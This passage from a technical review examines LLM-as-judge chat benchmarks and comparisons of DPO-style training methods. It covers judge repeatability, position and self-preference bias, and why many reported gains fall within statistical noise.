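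Li and colleagues propose a stricter measure. A pair of models scores +1 if the benchmark and the human votes both confidently separate the two and agree on the order, −1 if both separate them but disagree on the order, and 0 if either doesn't separate them. Averaged over all pairs, Arena-Hard scored 91%, length-controlled AlpacaEval 83% and MT-Bench 27%, although MT-Bench's rank correlation was 0.90.

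Two pairs of models in Liu and colleagues' results are closer to the comparisons in training papers. Human voters ranked Llama-3-8B 96th and its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, 103rd, but the successor scored higher on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and IFEval. Of the 70-billion-parameter versions, voters preferred the successor, which also scored higher on Arena-Hard and IFEval, but the older model scored higher on length-controlled AlpacaEval, with 38.1% to the successor's 35.6%.

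When a benchmark and the human ranking disagree on the order of two models, the human ranking may be wrong. In an example leaderboard that LMArena published with its software, OpenAI's o3 has a rating of 1,079, with an interval from 1,073 to 1,086, and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro has 1,075, with an interval from 1,065 to 1,085. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means o3 should win 50.7% of votes between them. The votes can't confirm the order of two models this close, so they can't show whether a benchmark orders them correctly.

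### What researchers use now, and which judges remain

Firm figures on which benchmarks researchers use in 2026 are hard to find, but the older ones are still used, with different judges. Tsai and colleagues reported length-controlled AlpacaEval scores in 2026, with GPT-4o as both the baseline and the judge. Yorke's study used Arena-Hard v2.0 with GPT-4.1. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary page from a software company, dates the last update of the official AlpacaEval leaderboard to December 2024 and recommends Arena-Hard as better maintained. The project added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025.

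The original judges are no longer available through OpenAI's standard service. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, a later version of that page, and *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, an independent record of that model's status.

| Model | Role | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Judge and baseline for AlpacaEval 2, judge for Arena-Hard | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Baseline for Arena-Hard | 26 March 2026 |
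| GPT-4, June 2023 | Judge for MT-Bench | 23 October 2026 |
| o3-mini | Baseline for Arena-Hard v2.0 | 23 October 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge for Arena-Hard v2.0 | 1 December 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | Judge for Arena-Hard v2.0 | 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI also listed GPT-4 Turbo for shutdown on 23 October, a date that has also passed. Google had already limited the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users in September 2026. GPT-4.1 is the last of these judges still generally available. OpenAI will withdraw it in January, along with the remaining versions of GPT-4o, the judge that Tsai and colleagues used.

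When a judge model becomes unavailable, nobody can add a new model to the old scale. The loss of a baseline model does little harm, since the benchmarks store its responses. In Dubois and colleagues' tests, Mistral Large had a length-controlled win rate of 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 45.5% when it judged itself, so a score from a new judge isn't directly comparable with the published ones. Google automatically sends requests for some retired models to their successors, so an old evaluation script can keep running with a different judge and may not reveal the change. To compare a new method with a result from 2024, researchers now need the older model's responses, or the model itself, and must score the old and new models' responses with the same current judge.

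## How reliable the judges' scores are

A judge's verdicts are repeatable if it gives the same verdict when it reads the same two responses again. They are consistent if they don't contradict one another, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They are valid if they agree with what people want. A judge that always chose the longer response would give repeatable and consistent verdicts, but they wouldn't be valid, because length is a poor guide to quality.

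### Rerunning the same judge

In October 2026 Yorke measured the repeatability of GPT-4.1's judgments on the 500 hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. Every run used the same pair of responses to each prompt, one from GPT-4.1 mini and one from the baseline, o3-mini. GPT-4.1 judged each pair in both orders, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts to score the prompt as a win, a tie or a loss. The judge was a fixed version of the model running at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token. Three runs on the same day gave totals of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but on average 21.2% of prompts changed outcome between two runs.

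Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched winner. A rerun changed the result for 43% of the prompts that another run had scored as exact ties, but for only about 5% of those with a clear winner.

Hosted models can give different outputs on reruns even at temperature zero, which should in principle give the same output every time. They process many requests together, and the grouping can slightly alter the rounding in their arithmetic. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that can change which one the model picks, and the rest of its reasoning may then differ. Nobody has confirmed that this explains the changed verdicts, but it is consistent with Yorke's finding that reruns changed just 2% to 7% of outcomes when the judge gave a verdict without reasoning.

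Repeatability also varies between judges. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on responses from ten models. The chance that two runs disagreed on a verdict ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2. Yorke's figure is higher partly because the two models were almost evenly matched, which makes close calls common, and partly because each outcome combined two verdicts, either of which could change.

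### Why errors cancel in a total but not in a label

Between Yorke's first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini. If each change is worth half a win, the net effect is 0.7 points. Had all 105 gone the same way, the total would have moved by more than 10 points. More generally, if 21.2% of 500 prompts each move by half a win in a random direction, the difference between two totals has a standard deviation of

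$$\sqrt{\frac{0.212\times 0.5^2}{500}} \approx 0.010,$$

or about one point, which is close to what Yorke observed.

A one-point difference can still change a model's rank when many models have similar scores. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in the three runs when scored against 27 other models by Arena-Hard's own method.

When verdicts become training labels, DPO usually gets only one label per pair, so there is no second label to correct a wrong one. Random errors partly cancel across many similar pairs, but they weaken the training signal. If 10% of labels are wrong, the average push towards the better response at the start of training is only 80% as strong. A policy that memorises individual pairs will also learn the errors. Yorke lists preference labels among the uses that this instability might affect, but did not test the effect.

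Iterative DPO usually pairs the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored, which gives some protection against errors in the judge's scores, but the choice of winner among several good responses is less reliable.

### Changing the instructions or the judge

Yorke also changed the judge's instructions and, in an earlier experiment in May, had changed the judge itself. The table's last column shows how many outcomes are expected to change from reruns alone.

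| Change | Change in total | Outcomes changed | Expected from reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the task as coding assistance | +0.5 | 23.3% | 19.5% |
| Put accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 20.2% |
| Give a verdict without reasoning | −4.1 | 41.6% | 13.4% |
| Use Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge | Under 0.2 either way | 38.3% | 19.3% |
| Use Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge | −4.0 | 35.0% | About 20% |

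Gemini gave almost the same total as GPT-4.1 but a different outcome on more than a third of the prompts. When GPT-4.1 was instructed to judge without reasoning, its share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Those instructions also left out the steps in which the judge writes its own answer and looks for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause. Only 26% of prompts had the same outcome in all 17 runs, which used eight sets of instructions.

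Yorke could check which judges were right in one case, because the programming prompt included three worked examples. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three, while o3-mini's passed them. In May, GPT-4.1 with the standard instructions strongly preferred the program that failed, but in August the same setup preferred the one that passed. Gemini and Claude both chose the working program, as did GPT-4.1 when its instructions put accuracy first.

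A different judge can also change how models rank, as it did for online DPO and GRPO on Arena-Hard. Ayyagari found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude Sonnet judges disagreed on the order of 18% to 29% of model pairs on that benchmark, although a limit on response length cut off some answers and may have affected this. Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in every rerun with Gemini, but only eight held with every judge. Rerunning a single judge therefore makes results look more reliable than they are.

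### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to prefer a response because of where it appears in the judge's prompt. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) gave judges from four families of open-weight models every pair of responses in both orders. The judges chose the first response 78% of the time. Swapping the order changed the verdict for 55% of pairs overall, and for 79% with Gemma 2 as the judge. Random guessing would change the verdict half the time, so a higher rate means that position is systematically determining verdicts.

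The order of the responses also affects stronger judges. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between two responses without any reasoning, swapping their order changed its choice in 58% of comparisons on AlpacaEval's prompts and 51% on Arena-Hard's.

Averaging the verdicts from both orders, as Arena-Hard does, stops either model from gaining by its position. But a pair whose verdict reverses becomes a tie, which doesn't show which of its two answers is better. AlpacaEval's random ordering spreads the advantage evenly between the two models, but individual verdicts are still biased. Anyone using a judge to label DPO pairs can have it compare each pair in both orders and drop the pairs whose verdict reverses, which doubles the number of judge calls.

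### Cycles and rankings against one baseline

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared three models at a time on AlpacaEval's prompts and looked for cycles, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They showed the judge each pair of responses in both orders and averaged the results. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the verdicts formed a cycle on 4.0% of prompts when the models differed clearly in ability and on 8.5% when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% in every case. Random verdicts would form a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was not much better than chance by this measure.

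Position bias caused some of the cycles, which were much more common on prompts where swapping the order of the answers changed a verdict. But GPT-4 Turbo also produced a few cycles in which none of the three verdicts depended on order. A judge could produce such cycles by applying different criteria to different pairs, just as the people choosing between gambles compared some pairs by prize and others by probability.

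These contradictions can distort rankings that rely on a single baseline, as AlpacaEval's does. The team ranked 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models had the same rank every time, and on average two rankings agreed on 61% of positions. After averaging both orders, the team found no strict cycles between whole models, but the win rates still didn't fit a single set of scores. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, GPT-4 Turbo should also have won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. A four-point gap is small for 805 prompts, and some of the changes in rank could be sampling noise between closely matched models.

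Their remedy is a round-robin tournament, which compares every model with every other and combines the results using a Bradley-Terry fit. This raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.950 to 0.964, with length control in both cases. Adding a model to a list of 20 then takes 20 sets of comparisons instead of one. Choosing only opponents close to the new model's estimated strength reduces this to about five, with almost the same accuracy.

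### Contradictions from ties and coarse scores

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) studied two further kinds of contradiction. In one, a judge's scores for two responses disagree with its direct comparison of them, which happened for 23% of pairs with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge and 28% with GPT-4o. They attribute this to the coarse scoring scale. If a judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3, both receive the most likely score, 4, although their expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6. Their method has the judge score out of 100 and uses the expected score, which reduced the disagreements to 15% with Llama-3.1-70B and 23% with GPT-4o.

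In the other kind, a judge may call A and B equal and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 15.2% of sets of five responses contained a cycle or a contradiction of this kind, and with GPT-4o, 24.3% did. Most of these inconsistencies came from ties. TrustJudge adds up the judge's probabilities for a win, a tie and a loss over both orders of the two responses and picks the outcome with the largest total, which lowered the rates to 4.4% and 6.0%.

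Contradictory ties are not always mistakes. If a tie means "too close to call", two small differences can add up to a noticeable one. The remedy works partly by making ties rarer. It increased consistency much more than agreement with human-checked labels, which rose from 80.4% to 81.6% with Llama and from 78.7% to 81.5% with GPT-4o.

The team also used the finer scores to label pairs for DPO. Using them instead of scores out of five raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 19.1% to 20.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.8% to 18.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. A different random seed can shift such a result by three or four points, which is more than either gain.

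### Style and factual accuracy

The best-known early criticism of the judges' validity is *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), by Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues. They asked Arena-Hard judges to rate responses overall and for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Across models, the overall score had an average correlation over four judges of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. These figures don't prove that style determined the overall score, because a judge's overall rating of a response may have influenced its style rating.

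Their second experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the responses themselves. The researchers inserted a factual error into each of one model's responses, and its score fell by 13%. Rewriting the responses in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%, and compressing them as far as possible lowered it by 63%. Few people would consider a sarcastic tone so much worse than a factual error. Even giving the same uninformative output for every prompt has achieved a high score on benchmarks of this kind.

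Arena-Hard's later style control removes much of the reward for padding and heavy formatting, but it doesn't measure tone or check facts. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of 23 models, the benchmark's rank correlation with human votes was lower with style control (0.882) than without it (0.905), even though the human ranking was also adjusted for style.

People's votes are not a test of factual accuracy either. Feuer and colleagues compared how several benchmarks rank eight models. The ranking from HELM, a collection of tests with known answers, had a correlation of 0.40 with the ranking from Arena-Hard, which uses a model as the judge, and 0.68 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, which uses people's votes. Even a benchmark that matched the voters' ranking exactly would therefore miss part of what tests like HELM measure.

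### Favouring their own and related models

A judge may also prefer its own responses or those of similar models. This bias is difficult to measure because a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model whose answers are better than a much weaker model's on every prompt could correctly choose its own every time, and that early measures would count this as bias.

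Awuni and colleagues avoid the problem by holding the candidate fixed and changing the judge, for example by testing whether Qwen's responses win more often with a Qwen judge than with judges from other families. A judge from the same family raised the win rate for all four families, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and by 6.7 on average. The same-family judge was always a different model from the one that wrote the responses. A simpler method is to compare how often a judge favours its own family with how often it favours others. This would have put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at zero, largely because Qwen's responses were better and Yi's worse.

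Familiarity may explain much of this bias. The judges assigned text from their own family about twice the probability per token that they assigned other text, and allowing for this reduced the estimated bias by 61%. Two other studies also suggest that the text itself causes bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge in a medical test ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate sets of story requirements selected from a common list, which carry no trace of a model's writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the sets had no names attached, but judges scored a set higher when it was labelled as their own, whoever had really selected it.

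The effect isn't universal. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) looked for a family preference in three groups of models and found none.

The bias can also pass to a model through its training data, which Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call *Preference Leakage*. They fine-tuned two small models on responses from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then had the same three models judge the results. They measured how far the win rate a judge gives its own student exceeds the average of the rates that judge and another judge give it, as a percentage of that average. If the student wins 60% of the time with its teacher as the judge and 40% with the other judge, the average is 50% and the measure is 20%. For Qwen-2.5-14B, the measure averaged 27.9% with GPT-4o and Gemini as the two judges, but only 1.7% with GPT-4o and Llama. The low figure doesn't show that those two judges are unbiased,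 because the measure can't detect a preference that both share.

The main experiment used supervised fine-tuning, but the same overlap occurs in research on iterative DPO. Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o as teacher, labeller, baseline and judge, and the gains shrank when open-weight models replaced it as teacher and labeller. The open-weight models may have been worse teachers, or the students may have lost some of the features that GPT-4o scores highly in its own writing. A judge from an unrelated model family could help distinguish between these explanations.

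### Agreement with human ratings

A direct test of validity compares a judge's scores with people's ratings of the same responses. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested two judges small enough to run locally, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each judge scored 300 responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen for 92.3%. The correlation with the average score from nine people was only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. On average, Llama's scores were 23 points higher than people's, and Qwen's were almost 10 points higher.

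The human scores agreed closely with one another, so noisy raters do not explain the gap. But the responses came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, far weaker than any model in current research, and both judges are old and small. The results show how much repeatability and validity can differ, but they provide little evidence about how valid a strong judge is.

In Awuni and colleagues' study, two researchers labelled 400 pairs and agreed on 266. The judges' verdicts matched the human labels on 57.1% of those 266 pairs. Always choosing the most common label would have matched 42.1%. The labels included ties, which make exact agreement harder. In the *TrustJudge* experiments, which used a different set of responses, the judges matched human labels about 80% of the time. Agreement measured with one judge on one kind of response therefore can't be assumed to hold for other judges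 or other kinds of response.

### What repeated and combined judging can fix

These benchmarks still rank clearly different systems in much the same order as human voters do. In Ayyagari's reruns, no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it, and the top model never changed for a given judge. Researchers can reduce the noise by running a judge several times. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs and more than one judge.

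Averaging repeated runs reduces only the error caused by the judge's inconsistency. If that error is 0.7 points and the choice of prompts adds an independent error of 2 points, the combined error is 2.1 points. Averaging ten runs cuts the judge's part to 0.2, but the combined error is still 2.0. Ayyagari's results follow this pattern. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge on Arena-Hard, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were too close to separate, and a perfectly repeatable judge would have left the same number unresolved.

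More runs don't remove a judge's systematic preferences either. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), rankings from a single randomly chosen judge did not become more stable with a larger budget, but they did when the scoring was split among several judges. A panel balances out preferences that differ between its members, such as a tendency to score models from their own family higher.

Averaging several judges' scores does not remove preferences that the judges share. Tiwari's two judges correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than either did with people, so averaging their scores would preserve some of their common error. If most judges penalise a sarcastic tone more than a factual mistake, a panel will do the same. A shared preference for some feature of style could account for the whole difference in scores between two versions of one model. Checking this requires people to rate both versions'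 responses.

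## What comparisons between training methods can show

When a paper reports that method X beats method Y by three points on AlpacaEval 2, a better loss is only one possible reason. X may have started from a stronger model, trained on more suitable prompts or used a better labeller. Its developers may have sampled more responses per prompt, spent more compute, tried more settings or picked a checkpoint that happened to score well. Another random seed might have reversed the order. X's labeller may also be related to the benchmark's judge, in which case the two are likely to favour the same style.

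### Checking a published table

Shen and colleagues compared AIPO with other iterative methods. These are some of their results:

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Snorkel AI's iterative DPO | 26.4 | 20.7 |
| | SPPO | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| | AIPO | 29.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Self-rewarding | 34.9 | 28.2 |
| | Meta-Rewarding | 39.4 | 29.1 |
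| | SPPO | 38.8 | 34.0 |
| | AIPO | 46.2 | 33.8 |

In the Llama group, the self-rewarding and Meta-Rewarding policies labelled their own responses, while SPPO and AIPO used PairRM, so the four rows differ in labeller as well as loss. SPPO and AIPO are the closest match, but they still differ in several ways.

| | SPPO | AIPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Same | Same |
| Labeller | PairRM | PairRM |
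| Prompts | UltraFeedback | Written by the policy, with UltraFeedback as a source of examples |
| Responses per prompt | 5 | Not stated |
| Rounds | 3 | Not stated for these rows |
| Settings | Tuned by PairRM win rate | Reused from a search on a 12-billion-parameter model |
| Choice of checkpoint | PairRM win rate | Highest Arena-Hard score |
| Repeated training runs | None reported | None reported |

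The difference in prompts alone could explain AIPO's lead over SPPO on Mistral. In a single round of ordinary DPO, replacing UltraFeedback's prompts with ones the policy had written raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 23.7 to 26.0 and the Arena-Hard score from 17.6 to 19.6. Both gains are larger than AIPO's lead.

Choosing the checkpoint by its Arena-Hard score biases that score upwards. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest score will then be about 2.3 points too high on average. Choosing the checkpoint on other prompts avoids this bias.

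Scores for the same model can also differ between papers. The final SPPO version of Llama scored 34.0 on Arena-Hard in Shen and colleagues' table but 29.8 in *S-SPPO*, which tested the released model. Different sampling settings or judge versions could explain the difference. *S-SPPO*'s own final model scored 31.5, so whether it beats SPPO depends on which SPPO score is used.

Copying a baseline's score from an older paper is therefore somewhat risky, especially now that the original judge models are no longer available. *LSC-DPO* (2026) left Arena-Hard out of its main evaluation because the published scores for its baselines came from GPT-4 Turbo. It re-scored some of the released models with GPT-4.1 instead. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) used GPT-4.1 for AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench to save money, so its scores are not comparable with most scores from 2024.

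### How large a gap has to be

If each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts counts as a win or a loss and the win rate is $p$, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{805}},$$

or about 1.8 points at $p = 50\%$. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error $\sqrt2$ times as large, about 2.5 points. Two scores must therefore differ by about 4.9 points to be distinguishable at the 95% level. The true error is somewhat smaller, because AlpacaEval's judge returns probabilities and not just wins and losses.

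Many reported improvements are much smaller than this. Yang and colleagues, in their paper on when DPO and RLHF are equivalent, describe their method as the new state of the art among those they tested. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 25.15%, against 24.60% for DPO, a difference of between four and five prompts out of 805. Its 2.6-point lead over the runner-up on Arena-Hard is better evidence, though still modest for 500 prompts.

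When two models are tested on the same prompts, their scores are correlated, because both tend to win on the easy prompts and lose on the hard ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the difference between the models on each question and reporting the standard error of those differences. If both win rates are near 50% and the results have correlation $\rho$, this pairing multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The required gap falls from 4.9 points to 3.5 at a correlation of 0.5, and to 2.7 at 0.7.

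The next table shows two invented cases in which X wins 415 prompts against the baseline and Y wins 390.

| Both win | Only X wins | Only Y wins | Both lose | X's lead | Paired standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 115 | 90 | 300 | 3.1 points | 1.8 points |
| 350 | 65 | 40 | 350 | 3.1 points | 1.3 points |

The lead is significant only in the second case, where the two models disagree on fewer prompts. The final scores are the same in both cases, so readers need the results for each prompt to tell the cases apart.

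Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is a poor substitute for testing the difference directly. *AdaDPO* (2026) reports Arena-Hard scores of 42.9 for DPO (95% interval 41.1 to 44.6) and 41.5 for its own method (39.7 to 43.1), and concludes from the overlap that the difference isn't significant. That conclusion holds if the scores are treated as independent, because the 1.4-point difference then has a standard error of about 1.2. But both models answered the same prompts, so a paired test could still find a significant difference.

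Part of the remaining error comes from sampling only one of the many responses the model could have written to each prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this sampling error from the error due to the choice of prompts. Averaging over several responses reduces the sampling error and, combined with pairing, can reveal differences several times smaller than could otherwise be detected.

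### Variation between training runs

Testing two finished models on more prompts shows more precisely which model is better. It doesn't show which training method is better, because another run of either method would have produced a different model. Xie and colleagues estimate that changing the random seed can shift a win rate by three or four points, which is more than many of the gaps reported in these papers.

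Suppose runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between one run of X and one run of Y then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points from training alone. Combining this with a paired error of 1.8 points gives a total error of 3.3 points, which raises the required gap to 6.5 points. Five runs of each method would reduce the required gap to about 4.3 points. Further runs would reduce it less and less unless the number of prompts also grew.

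### Twenty losses on the same data

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the largest controlled test of DPO's variants. It covers about 240 training runs in one codebase, with Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the main experiment, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each of 20 losses, with five seeds per loss, on pairs of the model's own solutions to GSM8K's training problems. Every loss used the same data, optimiser and learning rate. The table shows some of the results on GSM8K's test problems.

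| Loss | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6 | 1.5 | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% level, about one would appear significant by chance even if all the losses were equally good. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, giving a p-value threshold of 0.0026. No variant was significantly better than plain DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that the choice of loss changes results by about one point and that researchers should focus on other things.

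The test was too weak to support that conclusion. If both methods vary as much as DPO did, a variant would need to lead by about six points to pass the corrected threshold with five runs each. According to the paper, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one point, or 0.8 standard deviations. But detecting 0.8 standard deviations that reliably takes about 26 runs per method, even without the correction. One point is 0.44 of DPO's standard deviation, and detecting it would take about 80 runs per method.

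Many runs with supposedly different seeds also saw the data in the same order, because PyTorch's tool for distributing training data uses its own seed, which is zero by default. For 12 of the 20 loss functions, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss, and it is unclear what the spread in their accuracies measures.

After fixing this, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each. IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, and IPO's worst run beat DPO's best. Three runs per method are few, but they suggest that a real difference of about three points went undetected in the larger experiment.

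Nor did every variant have equally suitable settings. SimPO has no reference policy and compares the average log probability per token, $\bar\ell$, of the winner and loser:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\bar\ell_w - \bar\ell_l) - \gamma\big).$$

Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, while Shen and colleagues searched β values of 2 and 3. At β = 0.1, the winner's average log-probability per token must exceed the loser's by 5 for the margin to reach γ, which makes its tokens about 150 times as probable as the loser's on average. Almost every pair therefore keeps a weight near 0.62, whether or not the policy already ranks it correctly. This may have contributed to SimPO's poor result.

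### When the ranking changes with model size

SimPO was the worst of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. The last column of this table uses a more lenient rule that finds the answer in a response despite most formatting errors. KTO trains on responses that are individually labelled good or bad.

| Method | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 7 billion, lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
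| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Li attributes the reversal to scale and thinks formatting explains part of it. Formatting may explain all of SimPO's lead, since SimPO drops to fourth place under lenient scoring. Its two-point lead over DPO under strict scoring is also only about 1.4 standard errors, if the scores are treated as independent. SFT falls from first to last under both scoring rules, so the ranking changes with scale, but SimPO's rise to the top is much less certain.

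The 7-billion-parameter runs also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Li found little difference between LoRA and full training at 3 billion parameters but did not run full training at 7 billion, so LoRA might matter only for the larger model. The random seeds had no effect in the 7-billion-parameter runs, so it is unknown how much those results vary.

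The methods hardly differed on tasks other than GSM8K. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gap between the best and worst was 19.3 points on GSM8K but about half a point on harder mathematics problems and on general reasoning tests. All the models were trained only on GSM8K, and the study included no chat benchmarks. The variants also used fixed preference pairs, so the study tested SPPO's loss but not its rounds of self-play.

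Comparing online GRPO with offline methods bears more directly on the effect of fresh responses. At 1.5 billion parameters, an online version of GRPO reached 58.0%, nine points above DPO and ahead of every offline method. It took about four times as long to train as DPO, on twice as many GPUs.

### How much tuning can matter

A new method usually gets more tuning than its baselines. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) measured how much tuning could matter for ordinary offline DPO. They trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with different learning rates and values of β. They tested every resulting model on four chat benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and seven tests with fixed answers.

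With the 4-billion-parameter model, the best settings scored about 295 Elo points above the worst, which corresponds to winning 84.5% of direct comparisons. DPO's gain over the SFT model was smaller, at 176 points or a 73% win rate, and the worst settings left the model below the SFT model. A badly tuned DPO baseline can therefore make a competing method look better than it is.

Good settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes. The best learning rate for chat rose between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and then fell as the models grew. Mahadik and colleagues tested nine combinations of learning rate and β at every size. The rankings of these combinations agreed between the two smallest models and among the three largest, but a combination that did well in one group tended to do badly in the other. The best combination for the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave the worst overall result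 of the nine on the 4-billion-parameter model.

Changing the data had a similar effect. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the shared settings that worked best on Dolci, the main preference dataset, worked worst on UltraFeedback. AIPO's settings on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B came from a different model, so they may not have been close to the best for AIPO either.

The chat benchmarks gave the most consistent rankings of the tuning settings. The average rank correlation between two chat benchmarks ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, depending on the model's size, while for the fixed-answer tests it ranged from −0.10 to 0.27. Some disagreement among the fixed-answer tests is expected because they measure different abilities. At 4 billion parameters, the best learning rate for these tests was five times as high as the best one for chat. Two judges from different families, Qwen and Gemma, ranked the settings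 almost identically by chat quality, except for the smallest model, where their rankings had a slight negative correlation.

Validation loss, the DPO loss on held-out preference pairs, was a poor predictor of which settings would do best on the chat benchmarks. On a scale from 0 for the best settings to 1 for the worst, the settings with the lowest loss averaged 0.62 on those benchmarks. One reason is that β affects the loss directly. If the log ratios of the winner and loser differ by 20, the loss is 0.60 at β = 0.01 and 0.37 at β = 0.04, although the policy is the same. But the loss was unreliable even among runs with the same β. It measures how well the policy separates responses in the dataset, which Tang and colleagues found to be a poor indicator of the quality of the responses the policy writes.

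A short trial run was more useful, because after about 30% of training the ranking of the settings already correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90. Researchers can therefore test many settings briefly and finish only the most promising runs.

The study used one training seed for each combination of settings, so chance contributed to the gap between best and worst. On Dolci, the best overall results came at β = 0.01, the lowest value in the main grid, and an even lower one might have done better. Shen and colleagues tried only three settings for their DPO baseline (β = 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0), compared with six for AIPO. Their model and data were different, but DPO might have done better with a smaller β there too.

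### The closest controlled comparisons of iterative methods

No published study seems to compare several iterative methods on chat benchmarks with equal tuning and repeated training runs. The original SPPO experiments come closest, because iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO shared a starting model, prompts, labeller and method of choosing checkpoints, but each result appears to come from a single run. The DPO baseline was weak on both AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. It scored 7.09 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.51 for the starting model and 7.58 for Snorkel AI's model.

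*S-SPPO* repeats this comparison and adds its own loss. Its scores and response lengths for iterative DPO and IPO are identical to those from 2024, so they are not an independent replication. In the final round, the new loss leads SPPO by 2.2 points on Llama and 2.3 on Mistral. When GPT-4 Turbo replaces GPT-4 as the judge, the leads are 2.7 and 1.2. All four comparisons favour the new loss, but they involve only two pairs of trained models, and a change of random seed alone could produce gaps of this size.

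Other studies use different controls. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on preference distillation, used the same settings for their offline and iterative methods, though this can favour whichever method the settings suit. They scored the methods with a reward model rather than a chat benchmark. Oh and colleagues repeated their online DPO runs with several seeds, but they compared ways of selecting data rather than training methods.

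### A minimal fair comparison

Each control in this table addresses one of the problems above.

| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Starting model, prompts or labeller | Use the same ones for every method |
| Number of responses or compute | Fix both, counting generation and labelling as well as training |
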